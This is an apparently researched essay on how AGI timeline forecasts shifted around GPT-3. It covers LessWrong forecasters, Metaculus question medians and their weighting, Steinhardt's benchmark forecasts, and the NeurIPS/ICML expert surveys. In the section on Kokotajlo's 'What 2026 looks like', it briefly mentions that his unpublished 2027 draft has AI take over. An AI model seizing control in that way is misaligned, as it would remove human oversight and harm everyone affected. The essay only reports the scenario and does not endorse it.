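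Perez said he would have moved more if combining forecasts had been easier. One of the organisers then combined them for him, replacing the even spread in his breakthrough scenario with datscilly's forecast. This moved his median from 2046 to 2040, and he said the result represented his beliefs better. The shift came only from changing how he spread the probability over the years in which he had no particular reason to expect AGI, not from any new fact about AI.

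Another participant gave a 5% chance that current techniques alone would produce AGI, with something like "GPT-6", and could imagine moving that figure to anything from 1% to 25% after five more hours of thought. When forecasts are held this loosely, a shift of a few years may reflect little more than a few more hours of thought.

### People whom GPT-3 moved and people who expected it

Soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users, a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of its writing samples said their median for human-level AGI had fallen from 40 years away (about 2060) to 10 (about 2030). This was the largest shift that anyone tied directly to GPT-3. Another commenter was most struck that GPT-3 picked up on the task of writing Harry Potter parodies in several different styles. They were unsure whether that required reasoning, but thought that if it did not, reasoning might matter less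 than it had seemed. Branwen also admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to being surprised that such an increase in size did not bring diminishing returns.

Others in the discussion had already moved their dates. One commenter, who gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, panicked about GPT-3 at first but then decided it was roughly what people should have expected. The commenter wrote that anyone who had reason to shorten their timeline because of GPT-3 had misjudged GPT-2 the year before.

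A machine learning researcher with a background in neuroscience later described a longer series of changes:

| Prompt for the change | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| Studying neuroscience | 60 to 90 |
| DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo | 40 to 60 |
| GPT-2 | 15 to 30 |
| Continued success of scaling, rising investment and further study | 2 to 15, with 80% probability |

The researcher was recalling estimates from up to 15 years earlier, so the exact ranges are not very reliable. But the account lists GPT-2 as a separate step, and GPT-3 is presumably part of the last step.

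Not all forecasts in the safety community moved earlier. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, who forecast transformative AI in the thread, later shortened his median to about 2045. He then noticed that it had been about 2040 in 2019, before he read Cotra's biological anchors report. His median had therefore moved later overall, despite the release of GPT-3 in that period. He had come to think that large numbers of less capable models could do useful work and speed up AI research, but he also gave more weight to regulation and to the difficulty of making AI reliable.

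Karnofsky's estimate of the chance that transformative AI would arrive early hardly changed from 2016 either. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, he later put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The combined LessWrong forecast for 2036 was considerably higher, at roughly 30%.

Roy's forecast changed much more, but not until 2022. In March of that year, someone spent many hours explaining the scaling hypothesis to Roy, who had not expected AGI this century and could now see a path to it by 2040. A later forecast implied a median of around 2050. Roy had also realised that the original question mixed AI that can beat people at any well-defined game with AI that can do any task. The first seemed much closer, because people often cannot specify exactly what they want done. So some of this shift of more than 50 years came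 from interpreting the target differently.

### MIRI, OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic

In 2017, well before GPT-3, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, said that its staff gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability than they had a year or two earlier, though they had not reached a consensus. In 2021 its executive director, Nate Soares, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, close to Irpan's 90%. One of his reasons was that the gap between the AI of 1970 and that of 2021 seemed larger than the gap that remained. In December 2021, Yudkowsky conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

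None of these statements compares MIRI's views just before and just after GPT-3. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* had heard that MIRI's timelines had changed little in five years, because AI had progressed about as fast as MIRI's researchers expected. This is hearsay, but it fits the 2017 statement. If MIRI's staff had moved their dates before the GPT models appeared, they had less reason to move them again in 2020.

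The evidence about OpenAI's staff and the people who left to found Anthropic in 2021 is mostly recollection. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo recalled that Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and a few others at the two companies had expected AGI by 2026. Kokotajlo did not say when they held this view or what they meant by AGI.

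A commenter in *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Amodei's 2023 estimate that a model could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years. This is much less demanding than doing almost all economically valuable work, and Amodei had seen GPT-4 by then, so the estimate is weak evidence of what he thought in 2020. The company's bet on scale is compatible with many dates, since even a modest chance of early AGI could have justified it.

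### What a short timeline looked like in detail

In August 2021, when his median forecast for AGI was about 2029, Kokotajlo (2021) used *What 2026 looks like* to try to describe the years before that date, which a median leaves out. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then assumed it was true and wrote the most plausible 2023 he could, and continued this way up to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from his story quickly, since a detailed story can be wrong in many more ways than a single date.

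| Year | Some of what happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Models of about GPT-3's size learn from pictures as well as text, and companies train them further to be chatbots |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the hype is "insane", and revenue repays training costs within about a year |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models instead of building much larger ones, and AI propaganda spreads |
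| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and researchers get better answers by letting models work for longer |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful economic work, but world economic growth has not sped up |

Kokotajlo used the word "bureaucracies" for systems in which several models, or several runs of one model, share a task. People now call them agent frameworks. In the story, models also write notes to themselves before answering, a technique researchers later called chain of thought.

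He based the costs largely on Cotra's forecasts. By 2025 in the story, the compute needed to train a given model and the price per unit of compute have each fallen tenfold, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. He expected costs to fall about 50% faster than Cotra did in the near term, but spending to grow somewhat more slowly.

The published story stops before anything dramatic happens. Kokotajlo later said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, which he had found difficult to write. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI in 20 years or more had found the published part plausible without noticing what it implied. He thought AI with the abilities described for 2026 would already be close to speeding up AI research. A reader could reasonably have accepted every year of the story and still disputed that claim.

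### How the story has held up

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The story's most impressive prediction was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which matched Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024. According to the evaluation, the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones, and the story had, if anything, underestimated what AI could do. Two of its clearest mistakes were predicting that enthusiasm would begin to fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage.

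The grades are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, and some predictions were as vague as saying that hype was building. A commenter thought the prediction about fading enthusiasm had been exactly right. It is also hard to say how much better Kokotajlo did than other well-informed people, because nobody had graded a comparable story from 2021. He later recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that his story seemed about right.

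Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. He had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of propaganda he predicted did not appear. In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about propaganda, though he was unsure how much of it goes unnoticed. He had also expected the internet to divide into political territories, each with its own AI. He noted that the 2022 Diplomacy program matched people only when its opponents did not know it was a machine.

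He was also wrong about how agents would develop. He had expected developers to train language models on video games, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. Agents still arrived at about the time he predicted. He also underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

This record supports Kokotajlo's judgement of how fast AI would improve in the early 2020s. It supports his median of 2029 much less, because someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have accepted the same story up to 2026. He never published the part that set his forecast apart, the takeover in 2027.

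### The size of a typical shift

The table lists the medians people gave at two different times, and Cotra's revision. Dates are approximate where someone gave a number of years rather than a date.

| Person | What had to arrive | Earlier median | Later median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong commenter | Human-level AGI | About 2060, before GPT-3 | About 2030, in 2020 | 30 years earlier |
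| Participant who doubted quick economic effects | Radical economic, technological or scientific progress | 2079, in August 2020 | About 2060, in a later update | 19 years earlier |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050, in 2020 | About 2040, in 2022 | 10 years earlier |
| Irpan | AI that matches people at 95% of economically valuable work | 2050, in 2015 | 2045, in August 2020 | 5 years earlier |
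| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI | About 2035, in August 2020 | 2030, a year later | 5 years earlier |
| Shah | Transformative AI | About 2040, in 2019 | About 2045, after 2020 | 5 years later |

Five of the six moved their dates earlier, and the two middle shifts were five and ten years. Only the commenter with the 30-year shift linked it directly to GPT-3. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, but he lowered his probability that AGI would arrive by 2025 after learning that much larger models would require new software and more chip factories as well as money.

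Shifts of five years are also hard to distinguish from ordinary wavering in a forecaster's estimates. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her personal probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" while she worked on her 2020 report. If she had published a forecast on a different day, her later revision might have looked noticeably larger or smaller.

The sample probably exaggerates how far the wider community moved, because people who change their minds are more likely to write about it than people who don't. Almost everyone in the table took part in the same few online discussions, and participants in the LessWrong thread could read one another's forecasts before posting their own. Most of them gave no earlier number, so the combined median of 2047 shows what 14 people thought in August 2020 but not whether GPT-3 had changed their forecasts. To measure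 that, someone would have had to ask the same people the same question before and after May 2020.

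## How forecasting platforms moved in 2020 and 2021

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and earn points for accuracy, came closest to asking the same question before and after GPT-3. Anthony (2020) asked its users *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. The username presumably belongs to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site. The question has stayed open since, but its wording and the people answering it have changed.

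### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus users answer by giving a probability distribution over dates. The site calculates a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus distinguishes this from a prediction market because users state probabilities instead of trading shares. The site hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't sway later ones.

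Around 2022, Metaculus ranked the users on each question from the one with the oldest standing forecast (n = 1) to the one with the newest, and weighted them by

weight ∝ e^√n

With 20 forecasters, the newest five carry 54% of the weight. With 298, roughly the number on the AGI question in April 2022, the newest 22 carry half the weight. A few dozen new forecasters can therefore move the median by years even if nobody else changes their mind.

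### What the two questions ask

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), listed as opening on 23 August 2020, is a stricter version of the question. Each question requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| | Weak question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize, for typed conversation | Pass a two-hour test with text, pictures and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
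| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on Winogrande or a similar pronoun test | 90% on average on the exam questions in MMLU |
| Problem solving | Beat about three quarters of students on SAT mathematics, reading from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, counting one answer each |
| Acting | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

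Neither question matches the usual meaning of AGI. A system could meet all the weak question's conditions and still be unable to do most jobs, while one that did all office work might fail the strict question because it could not assemble a model Ferrari. GPT-3 was also more relevant to the weak question than to AGI in general. It had scored 77.7% on Winogrande, so a forecaster could reasonably expect a successor to reach 90%. This may help explain why, in August 2020, the weak question's median was about 2032 but the 14 forecasts in the LessWrong thread described in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* had a combined median of 2047.

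It is unclear how many users had read the conditions. In October 2020 the weak question still defined "an artificial general intelligence", according to a comment on *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (Linch, 2020). The commenter warned that the conditions differed greatly from standard definitions and wondered what share of forecasters knew this. Another commenter replied that most Metaculus users were probably used to checking the conditions. A later copy of the question, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), uses "AI system" instead and has "weakly general" in its title.

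The strict question's conditions changed too. They refer to MMLU, published in September 2020, and APPS, published in May 2021, so they cannot have existed in their present form by 23 August 2020. On 8 October a commenter was still inviting feedback on a new AGI question by Matthew Barnett, probably this one. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires at least 75% on every MMLU subject, but that condition was gone from the original by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Whatever its exact opening date, the strict question opened after GPT-3, so it cannot show what forecasters thought before GPT-3.

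### The medians from 2020 to 2026

The figures in the table come from forum users' posts at the time, later press reports and snapshots of the site. The forum users did not always say which question they meant, but the 2032, 2047 and 2036 figures almost certainly belong to the weak question. One user placed the low point in August 2020, when the strict question had only just opened or had not yet opened.

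| Date of the forecast | Weak question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open |
| August to November 2020 | about 2032 | |
| October 2021 | about 2047 | moving later during the year |
| Early spring 2022 | about 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Later in spring 2022 | 2036 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
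| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures for early 2020, early spring 2022 and spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Those for October 2022 come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which is mainly about a tournament for forecasters with good records. The most recent figures come from Metaculus and its October 2026 snapshot.

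The weak question's median fell by 18 years between early 2020 and August. The timing is consistent with a strong reaction to GPT-3, but there is too little data to show how many years of the fall it caused. Only about 20 people had answered when the median was 2050, so five recent forecasts could have determined it. None of these sources gives the median for May 2020, so some of the fall may have come before the GPT-3 paper.

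### The claim of a steady fall

The median forecast on Metaculus's weak AGI question was 12 years away in August 2020 and 26 years away in October 2021, so the predicted date moved 15 years later, although people often describe the platform's forecasts as falling ever since 2020. When the median dropped to 2036 in spring 2022, a forum post called this a massive update towards shorter timelines, but a commenter pointed out that 2036 was still four years later than the median in November 2020.

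The strict question has a similar history. In March 2023, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) plotted its past medians and fitted a straight line, which fell by 5.5 years per year. Extended forwards, the line implied that AGI would arrive in October 2025. Gwern Branwen replied that the points formed an upside-down V, moving later throughout 2021 and then dropping "like a stone" in 2022 and 2023. The first commenter then refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards. The new line fell by 16 years per year and implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023.

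Both dates passed with the question still open. A third commenter had warned that the conclusion can depend on the choice of curve, and saw one steep revision in early 2022 followed by little clear change. Later snapshots also show no steady fall, as the strict median rose from April 2030 to June 2033 during 2025, then fell to November 2030 by October 2026.

Two figures from secondary sources have added to the confusion. The Decoder states in its summary that the weak question's median fell by about 25 years in one year. The article's own dates, October 2042 and January 2026, are only about 17 years apart, and the drop of roughly 25 years is measured from early 2020. A later overview of AGI forecasts puts the strict question's median 50 years away in 2020, or about 2070. If the median was still near 2070 in late 2020, it would have had to move earlier to reach mid-2057 by spring 2022, but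 Branwen saw it moving later throughout 2021. The 2070 figure may come from the question's first days, when few people had answered.

### Why the dates moved later in 2021

One forum user wondered whether the weak median had risen because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4, and fallen in 2022 because Google's PaLM looked like one. Someone who, like Jones, had expected a model a hundred times larger within months had good reason to move their date later when none appeared in 2021.

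A rise of 15 years is harder to explain by the absence of a successor to GPT-3. Under datscilly's rule from the LessWrong thread, which uses only the age of the field, each year without AGI moves the median two years later, so fourteen months would add a little over two years. To move it 15 years, forecasters would have had to treat the lack of a GPT-4 as strong evidence against early AGI. Branwen found the trend puzzling because much of the research published in 2021 seemed to support scaling.

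Branwen also could not think of a pivotal event in December 2021, when the strict median seemed to change direction. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify a month, and suggested that people had begun to notice chain-of-thought prompting. Another possible cause is DeepMind's Gopher, which appeared that December. It scored 60% on MMLU, compared with about 44% for GPT-3, direct progress toward one of the strict question's conditions.

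Changes in who was forecasting could account for much larger movements. The weak question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 284 by early spring 2022, so most of the people behind the 2047 median cannot have contributed to the early 2020 median. In one month of spring 2022, the number rose from 284 to 354. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 70 newcomers would have had 87% of the weight in the median. Some earlier forecasters surely did update, so the true share was lower, but the median could have dropped by several years mainly because different people were answering.

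A forum commenter suggested that alarm about new papers had attracted these newcomers, but could not tell whether they were responding thoughtfully or following the crowd. Separating the two effects would require each user's forecast history. For 2021, even the monthly number of forecasters is missing, so turnover is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the rise.

Forecasts from a small number of people are not necessarily inaccurate. In an Open Philanthropy analysis of long-range Metaculus forecasts, accuracy was unrelated to how many people had answered a question or how long before the outcome it had closed. But those questions had all resolved within a few years, so they provide little evidence about forecasts that look decades ahead. With few forecasters, the median can also swing widely for reasons unrelated to AI.

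Changes in wording probably explain less of the shift, since both medians moved later in 2021 even though the two questions have different conditions. Renaming the original question "weakly general" should, if anything, have moved its median earlier, because users who had gone by the headline would now have a lower target in mind. Adding a programming test to the strict question could have moved its median later, but would not have affected the weak one.

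Forecasters who read the conditions loosely may still have made both medians less stable. In March 2023 the medians were about eight years apart, but on a separate question Metaculus users expected only 43 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Superintelligence should not come before general AI, so the forecasts seemed to contradict each other. One commenter attributed this to differences in criteria, and fewer people had answered the superintelligence question. A smaller mismatch remained in October 2026, when the AGI medians were 38 months apart and the expected time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28 months.

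Users also had little incentive to think hard about AGI, because Metaculus awards points when a question resolves, and most forecasters expected that to take decades. A commenter on Linch's post had seen people "piling in on the median" on some questions. Copying the median is sensible for someone who knows little about the subject, but it makes a forecast look better supported than it is. Linch, an experienced forecaster, thought that people in effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible) trusted such numbers too much. Acquaintances would ask for a probability, hear "I dunno, 10%", and treat it as a considered estimate.

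The weak question's conditions have since proved awkward. By October 2026 AI had solved long-open mathematical problems, but the question was still unresolved. The conditions allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more. The forecasters also gave a 25% chance to a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either many of the forecasts were out of date, or those forecasters thought an existing system might already qualify.

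### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Benchmark forecasts avoid some of these problems because they have exact targets and resolve within a few years. In August 2021, while the AGI medians were moving later, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned through the forecasting company Hypermind for four benchmarks. Forecasters could win money for accuracy. The two most notable benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, were also part of Barnett's bet.

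| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024, 52% in 2025 | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% in June 2022 | 68% |

The MATH forecast had startled Steinhardt with its optimism. He had expected the problems to remain hard for some time, and someone had told his research group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He wrote that a system that solved more than half of the problems would impress him. In 2022, a model almost reached the score forecast for 2025. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), he wrote that progress had been much faster than the forecasters predicted, and that he suspected the typical machine learning researcher would have been even further off.

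Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, as one participant explained in a comment on Steinhardt's evaluation, *AI forecasting one year in*. This forecaster saw a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside their 90% range if the software had allowed a wider spread, but thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above their 95th percentile. Another commenter recalled that the only MATH scores available in 2021 came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 prompted with a few examples. Nobody had yet reported results from chain-of-thought prompting or from taking the most common of several answers.

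Steinhardt's evaluation after the second year, *AI forecasting two years in*, places the first year's results in the far right tail of the predicted distributions. He had also underestimated progress, and from July 2022 he registered his own forecasts alongside the others.

The MMLU error matters for the AGI medians because one of the strict question's conditions is a score of 90% on MMLU. Forecasters who expected 57% by June 2022 would have thought 90% was a long way off. Gopher had passed 57% by December 2021, and Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, shortly before the AGI medians fell. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so this is only indirect evidence that Metaculus users had made the same mistake.

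Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covered all 259 of the site's questions on AI and found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for most benchmarks were close to the results. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Some of them had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Steinhardt had reasoned the same way when he expected slow progress on MATH.

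## Why surveys of machine learning researchers barely moved from 2016 to 2022

The people who forecast AGI on Metaculus and LessWrong chose to do so, while surveys also reach AI researchers who may never have estimated when it will arrive. In 2016, 2019 and 2022, survey teams questioned researchers who had published at the same two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML. Each time, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060.

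### Who answered, and what they forecast

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | May to June 2016 | September to October 2019, and March 2020 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 |
| People contacted | 1,634 authors from 2015 | 2,652 authors from 2018 | About 4,271 authors from 2021 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) | 738 (17%) |
| What machines must do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Same as 2016 |
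| Even chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 |

The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), whose forecasts could use only 296 of the responses. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) revised this to 2060 after small changes to the calculation.

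AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016 and 2022 surveys, described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. If respondents had learned only that human-level AI had not arrived in those six years, their forecast should have moved slightly later, since the earliest dates were no longer possible. It moved slightly earlier instead, which reflects some encouraging news about AI progress, but not much.

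Zhang and colleagues collected their last answers in March 2020, about ten weeks before the GPT-3 paper. The 2022 survey closed nearly four months before ChatGPT's release, so its answers reflect reactions to GPT-3 and its immediate successors, such as Codex, Gopher and PaLM. In the next survey, in October 2023, the combined date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The 2019 survey came before GPT-3 and the 2022 survey came after it, but they asked about different targets. The 2019 target was easier, so researchers should have given it an earlier date. If they gave 2060 for both, their timelines may have shortened somewhat between the surveys. But AI Impacts warns against comparing the two directly, because small changes in wording had large effects on the answers.

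### How much the wording mattered

For most questions about dates, each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the number of years until the chance of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others received fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance of arrival within each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

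Someone with a settled view should give the same curve whether the survey fixes the probabilities and asks for dates or fixes the periods and asks for probabilities, but fixed periods produced much later dates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a median wait of 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed periods. In 2019, fixed probabilities shortened the wait by about 43%. Zhang and colleagues report 57%, but they treat a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the headline dates average the two.

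Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The surveys asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This should be almost the same event as high-level machine intelligence, since a machine that does every task better can presumably do every job.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 |
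| Every task: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 |
| Every occupation: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 |
| Every occupation: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 |

Three of the four dates moved later, and the median for occupations moved 26 years later. The surveys "barely moved" only on the tasks question. The announcement that Stein-Perlman (2022) shared in *2022 AI expert survey results* called the 37-year figure biased because it left out the occupations question. But the occupations question received only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the 26-year shift could be partly noise.

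The researchers offer several possible explanations for the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four of them, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name an occupation that machines would take over last. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates later. They may also have been imagining when employers would actually replace people, although the question was about what would be feasible. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

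The answers were still inconsistent. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to do the job of an AI researcher in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. Yet the combined forecast for machines doing every task better than people, including AI research, was 45 years.

The statistical method matters too, especially for early dates. If one researcher in ten is certain AI will arrive within nine years and the other nine are certain it won't, averaging their curves gives a 10% chance by then, although none of them holds that view. Zhang and colleagues instead built a curve from the median respondent's values, which reduces the influence of extreme answers. Applied to the 2016 data, their method moved the 10% date from 2025 to 2032 but the 50% date only from 2061 to 2058.

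### Forecasts for single tasks

Respondents also forecast when AI would manage particular tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. These forecasts moved much more than the date for high-level machine intelligence, and they had started to move before GPT-3. In 2019, researchers gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 tasks. The date for a novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Researchers gave these earlier dates even though the 2019 wording was stricter, requiring someone to achieve the task publicly rather than merely be able to. The difference was not significant in every statistical test.

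In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what AI had done by the time he wrote. The table shows some of the medians he gives, which differ a little from the combined forecasts in the survey papers because the method is different.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
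| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good history essay for a high-school class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Not yet |
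| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would first do the first three tasks in the future, although it had already done them. GitHub Copilot, for example, had been writing simple Python code for a year. AI Impacts had kept these tasks so that the two surveys would match. Respondents may have found it so odd to see completed tasks on the list that they took them to be harder than they were.

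Alexander tested this excuse using five tasks that no AI had achieved when the survey closed but that his judges said ChatGPT could do a few months later. Respondents had expected these tasks to take four to ten years. Misreading the question cannot explain that error, though the judges' decisions were subjective. Even experts disagreed about when AI had met a target. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari games task as achieved in 2020, while Alexander listed it as unmet.

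The 2016 forecasts look better. Levermore (2023) judged that respondents had expected AI to achieve nine of the tasks by March 2023 and that it had achieved ten. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if AI achieved the task, 0 if not), so lower is better. Multiplying all their forecast waiting times by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29.

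That is good evidence that they judged the overall pace well, but not that they knew which tasks would come first. If Levermore scored all 32 tasks, someone who gave each a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. For the 2022 forecasts, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order researchers expected and the order in which AI achieved the tasks. AI had still not achieved the task they expected soonest, beating people at the video game Angry Birds.

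### Had researchers expected this progress?

The 2016 respondents expected AI to be writing good essays and answering factual questions by the mid-2020s. One explanation for the stable forecasts is that GPT-3 was on schedule, so researchers had no reason to change their dates.

The 2022 answers count against the explanation that forecasts barely moved because researchers saw AI progressing on schedule. Researchers who had been following that progress would have known that programs could already write simple Python code, but the answers suggest that respondents did not know this. Most 2022 respondents had also not taken part in 2016, so the earlier group's good judgement is weak evidence of what the later group expected.

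Alexander suggests that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task and several decades for a very hard one. Each predicted date would have moved six years later between the surveys if everyone had done this, and would not have moved if everyone had kept to a fixed date. The date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. This explains how the same kind of guess could look prescient in 2016 and poor in 2022, when some of the tasks had become much easier. It explains less about high-level machine intelligence, whose predicted date barely changed and so was fewer years away in the later survey.

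### Did they connect language models with general AI?

Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when researchers expected AI to do individual tasks and when they expected human-level machine intelligence. Between 2016 and 2019, the aggregate forecast for AI writing a bestseller moved 25 years earlier, while the forecast for human-level machine intelligence, calculated by the same method, moved from 2058 to 2060. So even before GPT-3, researchers could become much more optimistic about what AI would write without much changing their view of when it would reach human level.

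Many researchers doubted that language models were a step towards general AI, for reasons like those of LeCun and Mitchell, so they need not have overlooked anything. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in language processing, who had the most reason to know GPT-3 well, in May and June 2022. They split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language, and also on questions about the importance of AGI. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that scaling could solve real-world problems, so belief in scaling was less common among them than it seemed. This fits the small shift in the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. But Michael and colleagues' results don't link these opinions to dates, so they cannot show how much the doubts affected anyone's timeline.

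### How much thought went into the answers

AI Impacts estimated that the 2022 questionnaire would take about 15 minutes, most of it spent on other subjects, and asked respondents for their "current best guesses". The answers often look like quick guesses. In 2016, for example, the median answers for how long it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every occupation were exactly 50, 100 and 200 years.

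However, many respondents said they had thought about the subject before. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked how much thought people had given to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal", while 33% answered "a little" or "very little". Some may have thought about it without settling on a date. That would explain why question wording had large effects and why the surveys show no clear reaction to GPT-3, since people without a definite forecast would have had none to revise.

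Even survey respondents who give the question little thought should change their forecasts when a new model changes which dates sound reasonable, as probably happened after ChatGPT. GPT-3 was famous among people who followed AI closely, but by mid-2022 it had not yet made a near date for AGI sound normal.

### Whether different people hid a shift

The two conferences had grown roughly fivefold between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so most of the respondents were new. If the newcomers were more sceptical than the established researchers, their answers could have cancelled out a real shift among the established researchers.

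Differences in who was surveyed seem unlikely to have hidden a large shift. In 2016, neither seniority nor the number of citations predicted the date a researcher gave. Expanding the survey to other fields would also have changed little. Toby Walsh asked almost the same question in a 2017 survey, and the median answers were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

Where people had studied mattered much more. In 2016, the combined forecast was a wait of 30 years among those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years among those with degrees from North America. A sample with fewer people from Asia could therefore produce a much later date. But the share from Asia rose from about 31% to 39% between 2016 and 2019, which should have made the combined date earlier. Since the date did not get earlier, the newer sample may have been slightly more sceptical than its combined forecast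 suggested.

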